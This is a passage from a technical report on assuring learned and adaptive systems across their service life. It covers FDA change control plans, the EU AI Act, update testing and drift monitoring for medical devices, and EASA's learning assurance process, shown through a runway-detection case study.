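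One example is a learned runway detector, a frozen network that marks the runway in images from an aircraft's nose camera. It fails on an approach if, by the time the aircraft descends to 500 feet, it has marked nothing or something else, such as a taxiway. Suppose the detector may fail on at most 1% of approaches, and the developer demonstrated this at 95% confidence with 299 approaches and no failures.

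### Four kinds of change

| Change | Example | Evidence that lapses | Evidence that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| The surroundings drift | The airline starts flying to snowier airports | Failure rates measured on the old mix of approaches | Proofs about the network; computing time |
| The maker ships a retrained version | New weights, same program | Tests and proofs for the old weights | Tests of the program that runs the network |
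| The system learns in use | The weights shift after each landing | Every result for particular weights, as soon as they shift | Proofs that cover all permitted settings; limits that a separate monitor enforces |
| The hardware or the users change | A new camera; crews who have stopped cross-checking | Image tests; computing time; assumptions about the human backup | Whatever did not depend on the replaced part or the old habits |

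An update to one company's system can also cause drift in another company's system that uses its output. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a European regulatory think tank, describes a hypothetical hospital that links several AI systems from different vendors. The first estimates each patient's surgical risk. Another monitors patients after the operation and uses that estimate to set how readily it raises an alarm. The first vendor recalibrates its system on newer patients, in a way its regulator approved beforehand, and the system becomes more accurate for the elderly. But the same score now means something slightly different, so the alarm system may perform worse even though nobody has changed it.

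Users can also change the risk without altering any code. In another of CERRE's examples, a company that screens job applicants with an approved system lowers the cut-off for its shortlist on the vendor's settings page.

### Why developers usually freeze the model

Freezing the weights rules out the third kind of change and lets the developer decide when the second happens. Tests and proofs about the network stay valid, and investigators can replay a failure on the same weights. Freezing also keeps the fleet uniform. If 100 aircraft each learned separately, there would be 100 different detectors, and one aircraft's record would be little evidence of how another would perform.

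The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, had approved only locked algorithms and required a separate review for later updates, according to *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019).

Freezing a system doesn't correct for changes in its surroundings, and it gives up whatever the system could have learned in service. Feng and colleagues simulated a diagnostic program that its maker could retrain as patient data accumulated. They measured sensitivity, the share of ill patients it identified, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it cleared. The frozen version stayed at 57% sensitivity and 69% specificity. After 40 rounds, every policy that allowed updates had reached about 95% on both. The simulation exaggerates the loss from freezing, because the first version had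 learned from only 20 patients and no regulator would have approved it.

Waiting until next year for a better version would not help an adaptive flight controller that has to recover from wing damage within seconds.

### Approving changes in advance

The FDA now offers a compromise called the predetermined change control plan. The maker describes future changes when it first applies for authorisation, and can later make them without a new application if it follows the plan. The FDA outlined the idea in 2019, Congress wrote such plans into law in 2022, and the FDA issued its first final guidance for AI in December 2024. The current version is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025).

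A plan has three parts:

- The description of modifications lists the specific changes, and states whether the maker will make them manually or automatically, and everywhere or only at particular sites.
- The modification protocol sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain, test and release each change, with pass limits fixed beforehand.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all of them together.

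Plans are optional. A plan should contain only a few changes. The maker should be able to verify and validate each one, and each should keep the device within its intended use.

When the FDA presented the guidance in January 2025, it gave the example of an imaging system that highlights possible tumours with the help of a drug. The plan lets the maker speed up the software as long as sensitivity and specificity stay above a set level. If a retrained version is 20% faster and statistically equivalent in accuracy, the maker can release it without a new application. A version for use with a different dose of the drug would need a new application, because the plan did not mention that change.

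The mention of automatic changes means a plan could in principle cover a device that retrains itself. But *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* cautions that an authorised plan does not allow unrestricted autonomous learning.

Fibresolve, an authorised example, helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs, from CT scans. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Fibresolve's maker, describes how version 2 went through the plan. Version 2 adds a second network that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If those are missing, the software falls back on version 1.

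Version 2 had to show a sensitivity above 30% and a specificity above 80%, as version 1 had. It also had to be no more than 10 percentage points worse than version 1 on either measure. Both versions analysed the same 300 patients:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease identified | 34 of 83 (41.0%) | 37 of 83 (44.6%) |
| Patients without it correctly cleared | 188 of 217 (86.6%) | 191 of 217 (88.0%) |

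Version 2 passed, but these results don't establish that it is better, because the 95% confidence interval for the change in sensitivity runs from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 9.1 points.

The 10-point margin is generous for a device that finds 41% of cases, since it would allow a new version to find nearly a quarter fewer. The fixed floor of 30% matters more in the long run because it doesn't move when a new version replaces an old one. The maker had also tested version 1 on these same patients. It did not train either version on them, and reusing them once probably does little harm, but the results of a tenth version tested on the same 300 people would be much harder to trust.

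Few makers have used these plans. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Dabek and colleagues found plans for 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. They could not identify what was holding makers back. Uptake may be rising, but the evidence is tentative because the counts used different methods. The consultancy Innolitics counted plans in 30 of 295 clearances in 2025, and its *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026) found that 12 of 86 authorisations in that quarter referred to one.

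### The European rule for systems that keep learning

Under the European Union's AI Act, a high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment, and another after a "substantial modification". CERRE explains that this is a change that the first assessment did not foresee and that affects either the system's compliance or its intended purpose. If a system keeps learning after sale ("automatically adapting how functions are carried out", in the words of the European Commission's *Recital 128*), changes do not count as substantial if the provider fixed them in advance, had them assessed at the start and recorded them in the technical documentation.

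A hospital alarm that adjusts its own threshold between two documented values could therefore keep doing so without a new assessment, as long as the assessors had considered the whole range. The same reasoning applies to the pitch controller whose gain could move only between 1.5 and 3.0.

*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act doesn't specify in how much detail a provider has to define that range. CERRE notes that providers can choose how broad to make the first assessment. A broader assessment costs more at the start but covers more later changes.

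The European Union's rules for high-risk AI do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, partly because technical standards were late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, records that only one standard, on quality management, had appeared by then. Civil aircraft are largely outside these rules because the AI Act leaves them to aviation law.

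The transitional arrangements also give makers a reason not to improve old products very much. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply comes under them only if its design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

### Twenty chances to pass

Under either scheme, each update has to pass a test, and a long series of updates has the same effect as repeated attempts by one system. Suppose the maker of the runway detector proposes 20 successive updates that each just miss the limit, so each has about a 5% chance of passing the 299-approach test. The chance that all 20 fail is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so the chance that at least one passes is 64%, even though each test is sound on its own and nobody has cheated.

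The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% among the tests. With 20 planned updates, each may have only a 0.25% chance of passing wrongly. If the number of updates is unknown, update number *k* can have a 3%/*k*² chance. These chances add up to less than 5% however many updates there are.

| Rule | Chance that a given bad update passes | Chance that at least one of 20 passes | Failure-free approaches required |
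|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 5% | 64% | 299 |
| 5% divided equally among 20 | 0.25% | under 5% | 597 |
| 3%/*k*² for update *k* | 3% for the first, 0.0075% for the 20th | under 5% | 349 for the first, 946 for the 20th |

The correction makes the 20th update more than 600 times less likely to pass wrongly, but only about triples the number of approaches needed to test it. However, a good update is more likely to fail a longer test by bad luck, and each update must be tested on new approaches. Statisticians have found ways to reuse a test set safely, but according to Feng and colleagues, these methods cannot evaluate an update that relies on measurements nobody had taken before.

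Small losses can also add up if the test compares each update only with the version before it. If the rule allows a loss of up to two percentage points per update, ten updates that each lose 1.9 points would all be within the limit, but together they would lose 19 points. Drug researchers call this "bio-creep", and it can happen when each new drug only has to be about as good as the last.

Feng and colleagues simulated repeated updates to diagnostic software. An update was acceptable if it was at most five points worse on either sensitivity or specificity and better on at least one of them. Each update in a long series improved one measure slightly and worsened the other by twice as much. Comparing each update only with the latest approved version let both sensitivity and specificity fall from 79% to 72%. Comparing it with every previously approved version kept both at about 78%.

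Comparing only with the original version also has a weakness, because a poor original can let almost any update pass. In a second simulation, the original scored about 70% on both measures, and the proposed updates improved for a while and then alternately declined and improved. The software ended at 75%, compared with 80% under the stricter policy.

That policy also limits the number of wrong approvals, using a statistical method called alpha-investing. The maker starts with an error budget, in this case an expected 0.2 wrong approvals within any window of 15 rounds. Each test uses part of the budget, which the maker gets back when the test drops out of the window. Because the budget is renewed, wrong approvals can still accumulate over many years. Feng and colleagues suggested a full expert review every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between.

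These corrections assume that the surroundings stay fairly constant, but real patient populations and airports change. When Feng and colleagues made the performance of each version rise and fall over time, so that worse updates sometimes looked better, the policy approved some of them. Sensitivity and specificity ended at 63%, compared with 77% for a frozen model. Part of that gap depends on when the simulation stopped. Averaged over the whole period, the figures were 69% under the policy and 71% for the frozen model.

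### What to watch in service

Accident reports are a poor way to notice a gradual decline, so operators need signals that appear earlier. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) points out that a slow loss of accuracy does not count as a reportable event in the FDA's database of device problems.

UL 4600, a US safety standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, calls such signals safety performance indicators. The standard, written mainly for driverless cars, requires the developer to present a safety case, a structured argument that the product is acceptably safe. An indicator is a measurement with a threshold, attached to a particular claim in that argument. If the developer claims that the car leaves cyclists at least 1.5 metres of room, the indicator could be the number of closer passes per 10,000 miles. Crossing the threshold means that the claim is false and the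 argument needs repair, even if nobody has been hurt. The standard lets the developer set the thresholds.

A limit on close passes can be checked much faster than a limit on deaths. If the limit is one close pass per 10,000 miles, 30,000 miles without one are enough, compared with the 275 million needed for deaths. But this is evidence only about close passes, and the developer still has to defend the assumption that close passes are linked to deaths.

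For the runway detector, failures can serve as the indicator, because the aircraft's position record shows afterwards where the runway was. The airline might test the failure rate every week and raise an alarm if the observed rate is significantly above 1% at the 5% level. If the true rate were exactly 1%, the chance of at least one false alarm within a year could be 93%. This is the same repeated-test problem as before, except that the mistake is now a false alarm.

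One solution is a running score that stays valid however often anyone checks it. The score starts at 1. Each failed approach multiplies it by 3, and each successful one multiplies it by 97/99. If the failure rate is exactly 1%, the average factor is 0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × 97/99 = 1, so the score does not grow on average. Ville's inequality then guarantees that the chance of its ever reaching 20 is at most one in 20. If the failure rate is 3%, the score tends to grow and reaches 20, which triggers an alarm, after an average of 230 to 310 approaches, or about three days for a fleet that makes 100 a day.

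The score might never trigger an alarm for a rise to 1.5%, because the factor of 3 suits larger changes. Also, after a long run of successes, the score is so close to zero that a new problem takes a long time to show. Restarting the score at 1 every month fixes this delay, but the 5% chance of a false alarm then applies to each month instead of to the detector's whole life.

### Detecting drift before it causes failures

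Operators often learn the right answer late or not at all. A hospital, for example, may wait days to learn whether a patient had sepsis. In such cases, operators can instead check whether the system's inputs have changed.

AEGIS, the system that Afdideh and colleagues built, does both. They tried it on a sepsis predictor that they retrained ten times. For each new version it makes one of four decisions, and it separately raises an alarm if the version already in use appears to be at risk. These are the main rules, with limits that Afdideh and colleagues chose only for illustration:

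| What AEGIS finds | Response |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity of the new version below 65% | Reject |
| Sensitivity below 66%, or more than 1.5 points below the first version | Clinical review |
| Drift score between 0.30 and 0.70 | Conditional approval |
| None of these | Approve |
| Drift score above 0.90 | Alarm about the version in use |

The drift score comes from a standard statistical test. For each of 34 measurements, the test compares the distribution in a new batch of patients with that in an older batch, correcting for the number of comparisons. The published scores are consistent with being the share of measurements that had detectably changed. For example, a score of 0.412 corresponds to 14 of the 34 measurements.

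In one round, sensitivity dropped to 70.2%, which was well above the floor but 2.1 points below the first version, so AEGIS flagged it for clinical review. In the last round, the team used badly corrupted data. The new version's sensitivity fell to 42.8%, and AEGIS rejected it and issued an alarm about the old version. The team had built the later rounds to trigger the rules, so these results confirm that the rules work as written. Comparing each new version with the first also has the weakness that Feng and colleagues found. Versions in between had reached 75.3%, so a later one could lose 4.5 points from that level without a review.

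A better test used real patients from two hospitals and measured how well the drift score distinguished batches from the second hospital from new batches from the first. With 25 patients per batch, the result was 0.82 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. With 100 or more, separation was perfect. At the preset threshold of 0.30, there were no false alarms, and the score caught every batch from the second hospital once batches contained 500 patients. All the batches came from the same two hospitals, so this is strong evidence that the score can detect the difference between them but weak evidence that it can detect other differences.

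A drift score also doesn't reliably show whether a change is harmful. When AEGIS first included patients from the second hospital, the score rose to 0.412, yet the retrained model's sensitivity improved to 80.9%, though its specificity fell. It is more dangerous when performance worsens but the score stays low. Suppose an airport closes its runway for repairs and uses the parallel taxiway as a temporary runway. The images look much as they did before, but the correct answer has changed. Afdideh and colleagues state that their score cannot detect this kind of change, known as concept drift. Detecting it requires comparing the system's outputs with the correct answers.

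### Repeating the proof during operation

A system that adapts can also recheck its own guarantees as conditions change, using a technique called run-time quantitative verification. The software keeps a probabilistic model of itself and its surroundings, updates the probabilities from what it observes, and recalculates whether it still meets its requirements. If it doesn't, it searches for another configuration that does.

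The unmanned aircraft that met three others per flight shows how this works. It failed in 0.1% of easy encounters and 1% of hard ones, and its limit was a failure probability of 0.01 per flight. If a share *q* of encounters is hard, the failure probability is

1 − (0.999 − 0.009*q*)³

Engineers can derive this formula before the flight, so the aircraft's computer only has to insert the latest value of *q*. This helps because a full model check of a complicated system may take longer than the situation allows.

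Suppose that 100 of the last 400 encounters were hard. With *q* = 0.25, the failure probability is 0.0097, just within the limit. But 400 encounters leave some uncertainty, and the 95% upper confidence limit for *q* is about 0.29, which gives a failure probability of 0.0107, above the limit. A cautious system would use the second figure and could switch to routes with at most two encounters, for which the failure probability is 0.0071.

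The calculation can miss a recent change when it includes older data. Suppose 10% of the first 300 encounters were hard and 40% of the last 100. The overall share is 17.5%, and the aircraft appears to meet its limit comfortably, even at the upper confidence bound. At the current share of 40%, the failure probability is 0.0137. Using only the last 100 encounters would reveal this, but a shorter record makes every estimate less certain, so the aircraft would also change its routes unnecessarily more often.

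### A specification for the runway detector

A bound for the whole life of a system has to state what it limits and under which conditions, which changes the maker may introduce, what each change must pass, and what happens when service data look wrong. For the runway detector, it might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Quantity limited | Failure on at most 1% of approaches |
| Conditions | Daylight, visibility of at least 5 kilometres, standard runway markings, one model of camera |
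| Permitted changes | Retraining the same network on new images from that camera; no new inputs and no learning in flight |
| Test for each change | No failures in 349 fresh approaches for the first update, rising to 946 for the 20th, on wet and dry runways separately |
| Field signals | The failure score, restarted monthly; a drift score for the images |
| Trigger for restriction | Either signal reaches its alarm level: crews stop using the detector in the affected conditions until the maker finds the cause |
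| Trigger for withdrawal | The failure score reaches 20 again under the restriction, or the detector marks a taxiway and no other system catches it |

Testing wet and dry runways separately doubles the work, but the limit then holds for any mix of the two, so an airline can move to a rainier region without invalidating the evidence. A new camera is outside the permitted changes, so it would need a new approval. A real specification would probably set a stricter limit for marking the wrong place than for marking nothing, since a missing mark usually leads only to a go-around. A limit of 0.1% would require ten times as many test approaches.

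The failure score has to include approaches that end in a go-around. If the airline counted only landings, the record would omit the detector's worst failures, because the crew would have noticed them and gone around.

When a version is withdrawn, something also has to take its place. Going back to the previous version makes sense if a bad update caused the failures. If the surroundings have gradually changed, the previous version may do worse because it learned from even older images. In the last AEGIS round, the new version was unsafe and the old one was failing too. For the detector, the specification would have to require crews to switch it off and land with other aids, and the airline would have to keep those aids working and its pilots practised in using them.

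## How do aviation rules turn the criteria into verification and validation work?

EASA's *Concept Paper* Issue 02 (2024) lists what the developer of a learned component should demonstrate at each stage of development. It also works through a case study of a visual landing system by the Swiss company Daedalean. The system's task is similar to that of the runway detector in the last section.

The landing system is for light aircraft landing on hard runways in daylight and clear weather. Its only external sensor is a camera on the nose. A neural network takes a colour image of 512 by 512 pixels and marks the four corners of the runway. Conventional software then calculates the aircraft's position from the corners, smooths the result over successive images and shows the pilot how far the aircraft is from the correct approach path. It also estimates its own uncertainty. The pilot makes every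 decision, so EASA classes the system as Level 1, assistance to a human. At Level 2 a system may act under a person's supervision, and at Level 3 it has full authority.

### Two Vs make a W

Engineers usually draw the development of an aircraft system as a V. Going down the left side, they break requirements into smaller ones until they can build each part. Going up the right side, they test each part, and then the whole, against the requirements at the same level of the V. A learned component doesn't fit this process because its weights come from data rather than from detailed requirements.

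EASA adds a second V to the diagram, making it a W. In the first V, the team specifies the data, then trains and verifies a network. In the second, the team implements that network in avionics software and hardware and verifies it again. The requirements for the whole system, and the final tests against them, remain conventional.

| Step | Criterion | Main evidence | Who checks it first |
|---|---|---|---|
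| Operational design domain | Every relevant condition has a correct range | List of conditions, traced to the aircraft's intended use | Experts on the aircraft system and on the learned component |
| Data | Accurate, complete, representative and independent | Inspection of labels; statistics on coverage | Label reviewers; a separate group for the test images |
| Training | Similar data produce similar networks | Training records; results of repeated training | The development team |
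| Trained network | Error, stability and robustness within stated limits | Results on unseen images | The developer's verification and safety teams |
| Implementation | Same behaviour as the trained network, within a tolerance | Comparison on the same test images | The developer's software and hardware engineers |
| Target hardware | The same limits again, plus computing time | Tests on the aircraft's computer with its camera | The developer's verification and safety teams |

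In a certification project, EASA would review the developer's plans and evidence before making a finding. The landing case was joint research, so it produced reports instead of a finding.

### Conditions and images

Daedalean's list of conditions for the landing system includes altitude, approach angle, sideways offset, distance to the runway, time of day and weather. It also includes brightness and contrast, because they affect what the camera records. EASA expects experts to review the ranges of these conditions and how they depend on each other, but it gives little help with drawing up the list. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), from the German Aerospace Center, criticizes the lack of further guidance for developers and proposes a standard table format for defining the conditions.

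The images then have to cover those conditions. One method EASA suggests is to divide each range into intervals and count the images in every combination of intervals. Eight conditions with five intervals each give 5⁸ = 390,625 combinations. Some are impossible, but the rest are still far too many to collect images for. For the final check on the trained network, EASA asks for performance results covering all pairs of conditions. That is at most 28 × 25 = 700 combinations, which is practical. But, as with the driving scenes, a network that fails only when three conditions coincide could still pass.

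EASA looked to a research project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), for better methods. The project's interim finding was that developers have to assess the completeness of each data set case by case, with several tools and, usually, much expert judgement. One tool plots each image as a point in two or three dimensions. An empty area suggests missing images, and a dense cluster suggests too many of one kind. Another compares individual images between two sets, which can show whether the test images resemble the training images. A third uses entropy, a measure of how varied the data are, to find regions so complex that the data set probably has too few examples of them. These tools help an expert find gaps, but someone still has to decide how large a gap is acceptable.

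Completeness can also conflict with representativeness. A data set may need extra images of rare conditions to be complete, but then it no longer has those conditions in the proportions found in service. For example, a test set with extra low-sun images would give the wrong overall error rate unless the analysts reweighted the results.

People mark the four corners of the runway by hand in each image, and the network learns to reproduce those marks. Daedalean had several people label and check the images independently, and inspected samples using ISO 2859-1, a standard from industrial quality control. It divided the images by runway and by landing so that the test set would include runways the network had not trained on. A separate group prepared the test set, and nobody labelled it until the test phase. These precautions address dependent samples and reused test sets. EASA likewise warns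 that developers may need a new test set if a poor result leads them to change the data or the training.

### Training the network

Before training starts, the developer has to write down the type of network, the learning algorithm, the performance measures and their acceptable levels. The developer then trains several versions and compares them on "validation" images. The word has a different meaning in certification.

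EASA also wants evidence that the training result does not depend on chance. Daedalean repeated the training on varied subsets of the images to show that the resulting networks scored about equally well and that no small part of the data determined the outcome. This concern falls under Objective LM-11, "stability of the learning algorithms". If replacing a few images or changing the random starting weights produces a very different network, the developer cannot expect a retrained version to behave like the one it replaces.

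Daedalean trained the network with open-source software on a cluster of graphics processors. A developer who relies on such tools as evidence of correctness has to qualify them, which means showing that they work properly. Daedalean relied on them for this evidence as little as possible and planned to verify the finished network instead.

### Error, stability and robustness

Testers need to know how accurately the network must place the corners. Suppose a runway 30 metres wide appears 100 pixels wide from 1,500 metres away. An error of one pixel in that width changes the estimated distance by 1%, or 15 metres. From 3,000 metres the runway is only 50 pixels wide, so the same error changes the estimate by 2%, or 60 metres. If the estimate must be accurate to within 30 metres, the width can be off by two pixels at the shorter distance but only half a pixel at the longer one. Daedalean did this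 kind of sensitivity analysis to work out how corner errors affect the calculated position. It expressed the network's requirements as conditions on the errors over sequences of images, which is sensible because the smoothing software can compensate for one bad image more easily than for ten in a row.

Objective LM-04 requires "quantifiable generalisation bounds", each with a stated probability of being wrong. EASA accepts that bounds calculated from a network's complexity are often too loose unless the developer has an unreasonable amount of training data. A developer can instead calculate a bound from a large separate test set. For an allowance of 1% at 95% confidence, that set needs the 15,000 independent images calculated earlier. EASA does not fix the allowance or the confidence, so the developer has to propose and defend both.

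Objective LM-14 then requires the developer to check the bound against the test images. This check is useful only if the developer derived the bound beforehand rather than from the same images. Daedalean combined both approaches. It also relied partly on the smoothing software to stop errors from building up over time, which a bound for single images does not cover.

The other two objectives concern changes to the input:

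- LM-12 covers the stability of the trained network. Small disturbances such as camera noise should not change the output much anywhere in the operational design domain. This is not the same property as the stability of a flight controller.
- LM-13 covers robustness in adverse conditions. Test cases include snow and fog, images from outside the operational design domain, and images that someone has altered deliberately to mislead the network.

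EASA considers formal proof promising for robustness but notes that the methods so far work only for inputs close to particular images. Daedalean's evidence on robustness included saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the network's output. A map can usefully reveal that the network is relying on a building beside the runway, but it doesn't show how large the error would be in haze.

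The landing system switches off its guidance if it detects an unfamiliar image or estimates high uncertainty. The evidence must therefore cover this run-time monitor, including how often it misses a bad image.

### On the aircraft's own computer

The trained network then has to run on avionics hardware. Engineers remove the parts needed only for training, convert the network to another format and may use simpler arithmetic. They set a tolerance in advance and check that the converted network's outputs match the original's within that tolerance. The usual standards, including DO-178C, apply to the software that runs the network.

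EASA asks for the performance, stability and robustness tests to be repeated on the converted network, since that is the version the aircraft will use. Tests on the target computer and with the actual camera follow. Graphics processors are a particular difficulty because existing guidance does not account for the complex ways their operations interfere with each other, or for the non-deterministic order in which they may process data. EASA and Daedalean's *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (2024) has an appendix on whether such processors could comply with the current hardware rules. The concept paper concluded that they needed specific guidance, which did not yet exist.

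*Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) reported on the landing system project for the FAA. According to a press release carried by AVweb (2022), the system identified both runways it had been trained on and runways it had not, in difficult conditions. The system flew, but on uncertified, off-the-shelf processors because time was short. The team also had not written a complete set of system requirements. The case study is therefore most convincing on data and training, and weakest on the first and last steps of the W, where learned components have to fit into conventional certification.

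### What EASA would accept

Issue 02 limits which systems can use this process at all:

| Type of component | What EASA would initially accept |
|---|---|
| Trained on labelled examples, then frozen | Assurance level C or D |
| Trained without labels, then frozen | Level D only |
| Goes on learning in operation | Nothing |

Level C applies to major failures. EASA excluded levels A and B because it had little experience with its own objectives and lacked accepted ways of meeting some of the hardest ones. It set a lower limit for training without labels partly because methods for generalisation bounds were even less mature there. Developers also may not assign a lower level to one part of a learned component on the grounds that other parts protect against its failure.

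The landing system seems to fall outside these limits. Its failure could contribute to effects as severe as "hazardous", which normally call for level B. EASA could accept the system under Issue 02 only if the developer made the consequences of failure less severe.

The ban on learning in operation excludes a network that retrains itself in flight. The concept paper covers only machine learning, which may not include a pitch controller that adjusts one gain by a simple equation. A controller outside the paper's scope would still face the problems with DO-178C that Wilkinson and colleagues found.

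On 3 June 2026 EASA published Proposed Issue 03 for comment. According to EASA (2026), it adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which reasons from explicit rules and facts) and Level 3 systems, which may operate with no person present. A reinforcement learning system learns by trial and error, but its developers can train it entirely in a simulator and then freeze it, so adding the technique does not imply learning in flight. EASA's announcement mentions no change to the ban on learning in operation or to the limits on assurance levels.

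EASA may allow some flexibility on assurance levels. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the opening chapters, describes a proposed credit for systems that make operations safer overall. An EASA board could lower the required level by one, but never for the most catastrophic failures. If the 2024 limit still applied, a level B function could become level C and qualify. This would be a large change in practice, and a blog post is weak evidence for it. The 2024 limits remain the clearest statement of what EASA will accept.

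### From guidance to rules

The concept papers are not binding, but EASA was applying them to certification projects through special conditions in 2023. In November 2025 it took a step towards formal rules by publishing Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation and responds to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that the proposal covers assistance and human–AI teaming, and that the consultation would last three months.

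The proposal is a general framework. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* explains that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would build it into the regulations for each part of aviation. In a summary for a September conference, EASA (2026) listed the first proposal among its recent work but not the second. Until the second appears, manufacturers cannot tell exactly how the general requirements will affect the approval of an aircraft design.

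The same summary described MLEAP's three topics (generalisation, data quality and robustness) as central to making AI assurance feasible. Issue 02 left the most unsettled on these topics, since it referred developers to the project's later results for methods on all three.

### A shared standard, still in draft

DO-178C works internationally because both EASA and the FAA accept it. The equivalent for learned components is meant to be a joint standard, which SAE International calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. The committee responsible for it published the statement of concerns in 2021.

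The draft standard uses the same W-shaped process as EASA. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, the first edition covers only components that train on labelled data and do not adapt, up to level C. It leaves out information security and human factors. SAE's first ballot closed in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments. The committee then hoped to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft in October 2026, with a new target of 31 December. A report on what reinforcement learning would require is due in June 2027.

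The FAA has moved more cautiously on general rules and faster on individual cases. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, compare the two authorities from the manufacturers' viewpoint in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. They explain that the FAA's 2024 roadmap separates "learned" systems, which developers freeze before use, from "learning" systems, which continue to change. The FAA will approve learned systems first, starting with low-criticality functions. The roadmap contains no detailed certification rules. Instead, the FAA and the developer of each novel project agree on the evidence required, and the FAA records the agreement in an issue paper.

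| | EASA, Issue 02 | ARP6983/ED-324 draft | FAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Non-binding objectives | Industry standard | Roadmap, plus agreements for single projects |
| Levels covered at first | C and D | C and D | Low criticality first, such as D |
| Learning in operation | Not accepted | Out of scope | Left for later |
| Main evidence | Results from each step of the W | Results from each step of the W | Measured properties of the deployed system |
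| Still undecided | Pass limits; levels A and B; graphics processors | Levels A and B; reinforcement learning | General rules; how to approve learning systems |

To sell in both markets, a manufacturer may have to prepare two sets of evidence. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that the extra cost could make some learned functions uneconomic, and they would like the two authorities to review pilot projects together.

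### What has been approved so far?

The clearest precedent is a function Collins developed to recommend a cruising altitude to the pilot. It uses a compact neural network in place of a calculation that needed much more computing power. Collins chose this function because a mistake would do little harm, and the function is at level D. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network, its operational design domain, its training data and its test results. The FAA then approved an issue paper setting out how such evidence could satisfy the rules for several types of equipment.

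An approved issue paper settles how a developer may show compliance, but the equipment itself still needs approval. The issue paper's approval also provides little evidence about harder cases, because Dmitriev and colleagues had already concluded that a frozen network could meet every level D objective of DO-178C.

In Europe, Bezzecchi and colleagues reported that several manufacturers had applied to EASA and that the first formal approvals were likely by the end of 2025. EASA's September 2026 summary did not name any approvals. It described developers as already exploring AI to assist aircrew, which does not suggest that approvals had become routine.

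The FAA is sponsoring research on the most critical functions. Its *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) applies an approach called Overarching Properties to a level A function. Instead of following a fixed list of development steps, the developer argues that the intended behaviour is the right one, that the system implements it correctly, and that anything extra in the system does no unacceptable harm. This is a research report and does not commit the FAA to approving a learned component at that level.

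### Does a good process prove good performance?

The FAA has objected that the joint standard emphasises how developers build a component over how well the deployed component works. In meetings with manufacturers, it listed six properties it wants them to set requirements for and then demonstrate on the deployed system. Most of them have a counterpart in EASA's objectives:

| FAA property | Example for the landing system | Closest EASA objective |
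|---|---|---|
| Precision | Distance between the marked and true corners | Performance on test images (LM-09) |
| Behaviour | What it marks when the image is outside its domain | Robustness (LM-13) |
| Expected error | Likely corner error in service | Generalisation bounds (LM-04) |
| Level of confidence | Statistical confidence in the calculated corners | Generalisation bounds (LM-04) |
| Sensitivity | Movement of a corner when the image changes slightly | Stability (LM-12) |
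| Data completeness | Share of the permitted conditions that the images cover | Data verification (DM-07) |

The overlap supports EASA's position that learning assurance is more than paperwork. Under EASA's definition, the component must meet its requirements "at a specified level of performance", and the developer has to measure that performance on the converted network and give the results to the safety assessors. The standards committee made a similar case to the FAA. It said its own draft was performance-based because safety in machine learning amounts to meeting performance thresholds with acceptable errors.

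Both documents ask for measured performance, which answers part of the objection, but EASA lets the developer set the acceptable levels, so two teams could meet the same objective with networks of very different quality. The system's safety assessment should prevent this by deriving those levels from the permitted failure rate. For the landing system, this would mean deriving the permitted corner error from the permitted rate of dangerous approaches, a derivation the case study does not complete.

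Measured performance is not enough by itself either. Evidence that the test images were independent and representative comes from how they were collected, and a bound on the error per image does not establish a failure rate per hour. Regulators therefore have to accept some process evidence in place of measurements, as they already do for conventional software. How much a well-run W-shaped process reduces the failure rate is still a matter of judgement, which helps explain why EASA and the standards committee both stopped at level C.

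## Can one criterion cover deterministic and non-deterministic systems alike?

A passenger has no reason to care whether the software landing the aircraft is a set of rules, a neural network or a controller that retunes itself, as long as the aircraft lands safely. Some people conclude that authorities should hold every system to the same limit on harm. Others want extra criteria for non-deterministic systems. A third proposal is to ask every developer for a structured argument that the system is safe, with evidence suited to the technology.

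### Two ways to avoid a collision

Collision avoidance offers the best case for judging by outcomes, because engineers have compared two systems designed in very different ways. TCAS II, which large airliners have carried for decades, follows rules that people wrote. It estimates the time until another aircraft will be closest. If that time is below a threshold of 15 to 35 seconds, depending on altitude, and the two aircraft would pass too close together, it compares a standard climb with a standard descent. It then tells the pilot to make whichever gives more separation, at the lowest rate that keeps the aircraft far enough apart.

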